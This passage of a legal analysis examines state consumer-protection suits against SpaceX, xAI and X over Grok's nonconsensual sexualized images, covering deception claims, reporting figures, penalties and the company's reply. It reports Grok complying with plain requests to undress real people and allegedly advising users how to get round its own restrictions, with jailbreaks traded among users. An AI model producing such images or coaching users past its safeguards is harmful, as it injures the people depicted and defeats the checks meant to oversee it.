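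This looks like the most promising of the deception claims, because the promise was specific and dated, and anyone could test it. But X limited its worldwide promise of 14 January to the @Grok account, so the company can say pictures from the app don't contradict it. Virginia could reply that ordinary readers took the announcement to mean the problem was fixed. It could also avoid that argument by using evidence about @Grok itself, such as the nonconsensual images that Fontana and colleagues found in February and March.

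The claim is limited in time, however. Grok had made most of the pictures by 14 January, so even a complete win on this point would not make the companies liable for the surge.

### Known risks and the reports to the CyberTipline

Oregon also claims that the companies failed to disclose risks they knew about. Part of its evidence comes from reports of suspected child exploitation that the companies sent to the CyberTipline. xAI has sent more than 135,000 since the start of 2025. Reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88 percent.

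These numbers show that the companies knew people were using their services to exploit children. They are much weaker evidence of what Grok made, because X must also report abusive material that users upload, and a company that searches harder will find more. If the 73,604 reports xAI mentioned in the Minnesota case were all it made in 2026, at least two thirds of January's total came from X Corp. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of X Corp.'s reports concerned pictures that @Grok had posted. The warnings that X's safety staff reportedly gave management would be better evidence, if Oregon can get the messages or testimony from the people who wrote them.

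Oregon also argues that the platforms' large audience meant harmful pictures could reach many people quickly. According to SpaceX's filings, Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users in the year to March 2026, of whom roughly 117 million used Grok's AI features. The size of the audience affects how serious the undisclosed risk was, but not whether the companies hid it.

### Unconscionable practices and the design of the product

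Oregon's third claim is that the companies acted unconscionably by releasing an image generator without safeguards they knew it needed, and by using spicy mode to set Grok apart from its competitors and attract users. Duncan (2026), in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, quotes Rayfield as saying that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place".

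Oregon's claim that a dangerous design is an unconscionable tactic is the most ambitious in either suit. The state's statute gives examples of these tactics, such as knowingly taking advantage of a customer's ignorance, and most concern how customers are treated in a sale. A judge may add to the list, but Oregon will have to explain why a dangerous design belongs on it. This will be hardest where the victims were never customers.

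Virginia makes much the same accusation in its deception case. It alleges that the defendants "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a lagging product, while most large AI developers designed their products to be unable to make sexualized images. Virginia overstates how secure the competitors were, since people had found ways to get bikini pictures out of ChatGPT and Gemini, but the Reuters comparison in January supports the general point.

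Virginia also quotes the lines about good intent and age in Grok's published system prompts as evidence that the company imposed few limits on sexual content. The companies will no doubt point out that the same prompts forbade child sexual abuse material. Virginia is less convincing when it treats xAI's boast that Grok had a "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives knew what the tool could do, because a company can advertise a rude chatbot without expecting it to undress people in images.

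One date in the Virginia complaint may understate the state's case. Rankin reports that Virginia alleges Grok's image features reached all users in December 2025. But the companies told the Canadian privacy commissioner that people could already request edits from @Grok about eight months before that, which would give the companies much longer to notice the problem.

### Why the states chose consumer law

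Both states brought civil consumer cases rather than relying on the criminal laws on NCII and CSAM that the letter had raised. Under those laws, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company knew about each illegal image. In a civil consumer case, the state normally has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, and it can present a whole course of conduct at once.

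Consumer law can also apply to what X said about the bikini pictures, whether or not the pictures themselves are illegal. X announced that @Grok would stop making them from photographs of real people, and that announcement can be deceptive if it was untrue.

The other advantage is that a claim that the company's own promises were false largely avoids a Section 230 defense, as in Baltimore's suit. A claim about Grok's design is somewhat more exposed to that defense, though the states can answer that the company could have complied by building a safer tool, without reviewing any posts.

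Virginia has already won an early ruling on this argument against another company. In January 2025 its previous attorney general, Jason Miyares, sued TikTok under the same consumer statute, alleging among other things that it designed its app to addict teenagers. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Judge Richard B. Campbell of the Richmond City Circuit Court let the case proceed on 24 October 2025. The Virginia Attorney General's Office announced that TikTok had lost on every point, including its defenses under Section 230 and the First Amendment.

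The ruling is encouraging for Jones, and Grok is an easier target than TikTok because it makes the pictures itself. But Campbell decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue, and another trial judge does not have to agree. In the new suits, Section 230 is most likely to block the claims that blame X for leaving up copies that users had reposted.

Another problem is that Virginia's consumer law does not necessarily protect the people with the worst injuries. Virginia's earlier complaint against Meta, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Virginia Attorney General Targets Meta for Consumer Protection Violations*, shows that the state has to plead that the company was a "supplier" in "consumer transactions" and, for penalties, that it acted willfully. A woman who has no X account, and whose picture a stranger gave to Grok, made no transaction with anyone. This is probably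 why Jones, in the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, says the suit is about "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", whom he says the company misled.

### The remedies and the price of a violation

Both states want court orders against the practices, civil penalties, their legal costs and the surrender of profits. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Oregon wants the company to give up whatever it has earned from the tool.

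Virginia asks for $2,500 for each willful violation and leaves the number of violations to be proved at trial. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) gives the figure as "up to" $2,500, so a judge could award less. How much the companies might owe depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. The numbers in this table are only illustrations.

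| What counts as one violation | Number | Total at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading public statement | 10 | $25,000 |
| A day between 14 January and the filing of the suit | 314 | $785,000 |
| A proven violation of any kind | 1,000 | $2.5 million |
| A sexualized image of an apparent child (CCDH estimate, worldwide) | 23,000 | $57.5 million |
| A Virginian with an X account, taking "millions" as two million | 2,000,000 | $5 billion |
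| A sexualized image of anyone (CCDH estimate, worldwide) | 3,000,000 | $7.5 billion |

The largest total is 300,000 times the smallest, so the parties will fight over the count. On a deception claim, the company can naturally argue that it made a handful of statements and so committed a handful of violations. Virginia can reply that each resident who relied on a false statement was deceived separately. Counting images suits the design claim better, but the CCDH's totals are worldwide, and a Virginia court is unlikely to penalize a picture of a Brazilian woman that an Irish user requested. A penalty in the billions would also invite a challenge under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines.

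Virginia must also prove willfulness. Its statute makes this easier if the attorney general notified a company by certified mail that a practice violated the act and the company continued it. The January letter may not qualify because it raised possible violations of laws on intimate images and child abuse material, rather than of the act. It is still useful evidence of what xAI knew from 23 January onward.

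Oregon's law is harsher, with a maximum of $25,000 for each willful violation. A thousand violations there could cost $25 million.

The amounts in the upper half of the table would be trivial for a company of SpaceX's size, so the other remedies may matter more. One is the surrender of profits, which is difficult to calculate. Virginia argues that when X put Grok's image replies behind a paywall in January, "it simply made that generation profitable". To collect, the state would have to work out how many people subscribed to make sexual pictures of others, and what the company earned from them after costs. If image editing lost money, there may be little to surrender, however many users it attracted.

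The court orders could do the most for future victims, but only if they are specific. The states could check compliance with an order to submit Grok to independent testing or to keep certain filters in place, whereas an order to stop deceiving consumers mostly repeats the law.

### The company's reply

SpaceXSI posted a response on X on the day of the filing and sent it to reporters. The company called protecting children "non-negotiable" and sexual content involving minors, whether real or AI-generated, "abhorrent". It said that such content and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok.

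The company blamed users, saying that the people who tried to make this material with Grok Imagine had deliberately broken its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that when some of these "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool earlier in the year, it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections, which are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. It said it keeps testing and adjusting them as abusers change their tactics.

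The company also said that classifiers screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every result afterwards. It said it takes action against accounts and notifies law enforcement when someone tries to get around the safeguards. It called attempts to create the material a serious crime, said that those responsible should face prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law", and promised to keep working with the authorities.

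Some of this is fair, since people did trade jailbreaks, as Virginia itself alleges, and police have made arrests after reports from the companies. But most of the users in January seem to have asked in plain words rather than worked aggressively, and Grok complied. "Promptly" is also an overstatement, because the company took more than ten days to introduce its first technical restriction.

xAI's record of reporting to the police is weaker than the statement suggests. Oregon cites data given to Congress showing that fewer than 13,500 of xAI's more than 135,000 reports, or less than one in ten, were initially actionable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. A report with too little detail to identify anyone meets a legal duty but does little to help catch an offender.

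The statement does not address the central charge, that the companies made untrue claims to the public. Its assurance that classifiers check "every" prompt and output may even give the states new material, because it is a factual claim about a product that investigators can test.

### What the states still have to prove

Rankin notes that both suits draw heavily on news organizations' investigations. That is normal for a complaint, because at the first stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true. At trial, however, a newspaper article is usually hearsay if offered to prove that the events it describes happened. Oregon and Virginia would therefore need either to have the reporters or researchers testify, which journalists often resist, or to repeat the tests themselves and keep careful records.

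Testing Grok now would also help with the request for court orders. According to The Record, the states allege that Grok can still make nonconsensual sexualized images and "even advises users how to circumvent" its restrictions. A chatbot's advice about its own filters may be wrong, so the strength of this allegation depends on whether the advice works when someone follows it. Virginia's own attempts reportedly gave inconsistent results.

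The companies hold much of the remaining evidence. Internal messages could show who decided to release the editing tools without better filters, what warnings they had received, and whether anyone at X knew that the January announcements were inaccurate. The states can demand these records once the case gets past an early motion to dismiss. Virginia may already have some, since the company knew in October that the state was considering action, but the state's reliance on press reports suggests it did not get many.

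The states will also need local evidence, because the large figures in both suits cover all of X. The Record reports that Jones and Rayfield said Grok's output had victimized millions of people, but nobody has shown that, since the CCDH's three million is an estimate of images, not victims. X's account records could establish how many Virginians requested such pictures or saw the safety promises. Finding the Virginians who appeared in the pictures will be harder unless they come forward.

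### The suits and the letter's demands

The suits repeat the letter's claim in almost the same words. In January the attorneys general wrote that the ability to make nonconsensual images "appeared to be a feature, not a bug". Rayfield now says the missing safety measures were "considered a feature, not a bug", and Virginia calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Both states have dropped the qualifier "appeared" and will have to prove what they previously only suspected.

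Oregon and Virginia have carried over less of what the letter asked for. The letter first demanded that xAI remove Grok's ability to make nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, not merely put it behind a paywall. The court orders the states request could come close to that if a judge accepts their claims about Grok's design. If the states win only on their deception claims, xAI could comply by promising less.

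The letter also demanded that xAI remove the existing images, suspend and report the users responsible, and let people on X block Grok from their posts. The remedies reported so far include none of these. Oregon cites the images that stayed online as evidence of broken promises, but is not reported to have asked a court to order their removal. It also describes how users could alter a stranger's photograph by tagging @Grok, but has not publicly asked for a setting to prevent this. The states could still obtain such measures through a settlement or a detailed court order, and Duncan referred to "significant new protections" in the announcement for Oregon.

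The suits seek money, which the letter never mentioned. They can also compel an answer, because a defendant that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

### New Mexico follows

Eight days later, on 1 December, New Mexico became the third signatory to sue, when its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed an 83-page complaint in state court in Santa Fe. Unlike Oregon and Virginia, New Mexico named Musk personally, as MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) reports. It is the first state to try to hold an individual responsible, as the Consumer Federation of America had urged. It will have to tie Musk to particular decisions, because owning or running a company does not by itself make someone liable for its actions.

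New Mexico also seems to have more local evidence. It alleges that Grok generated dozens of pornographic or sexualized images of residents, including adults and minors, and that some of the child sexual abuse material showed real children living in the state. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), Torrez says employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to making such material, though his office's announcement gives no dates for the warnings. He also alleges that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X "without notice or consent".

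*New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that the legal basis is again consumer protection. New Mexico wants the defendants' profits and $5,000 for each willful violation, twice Virginia's figure. If the court counted only images of identified residents, 50 such images would bring $250,000. That is a small sum, but each image would be a provable injury to a particular person, unlike the images counted in the worldwide estimates.

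No other signatory is known to have sued over Grok's images by early December. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) (the headline refers to New Mexico) mentions legal action by eight more states, but against AI platforms in general. All three attorneys general who have sued over Grok are Democrats, although Republicans also signed the letter.
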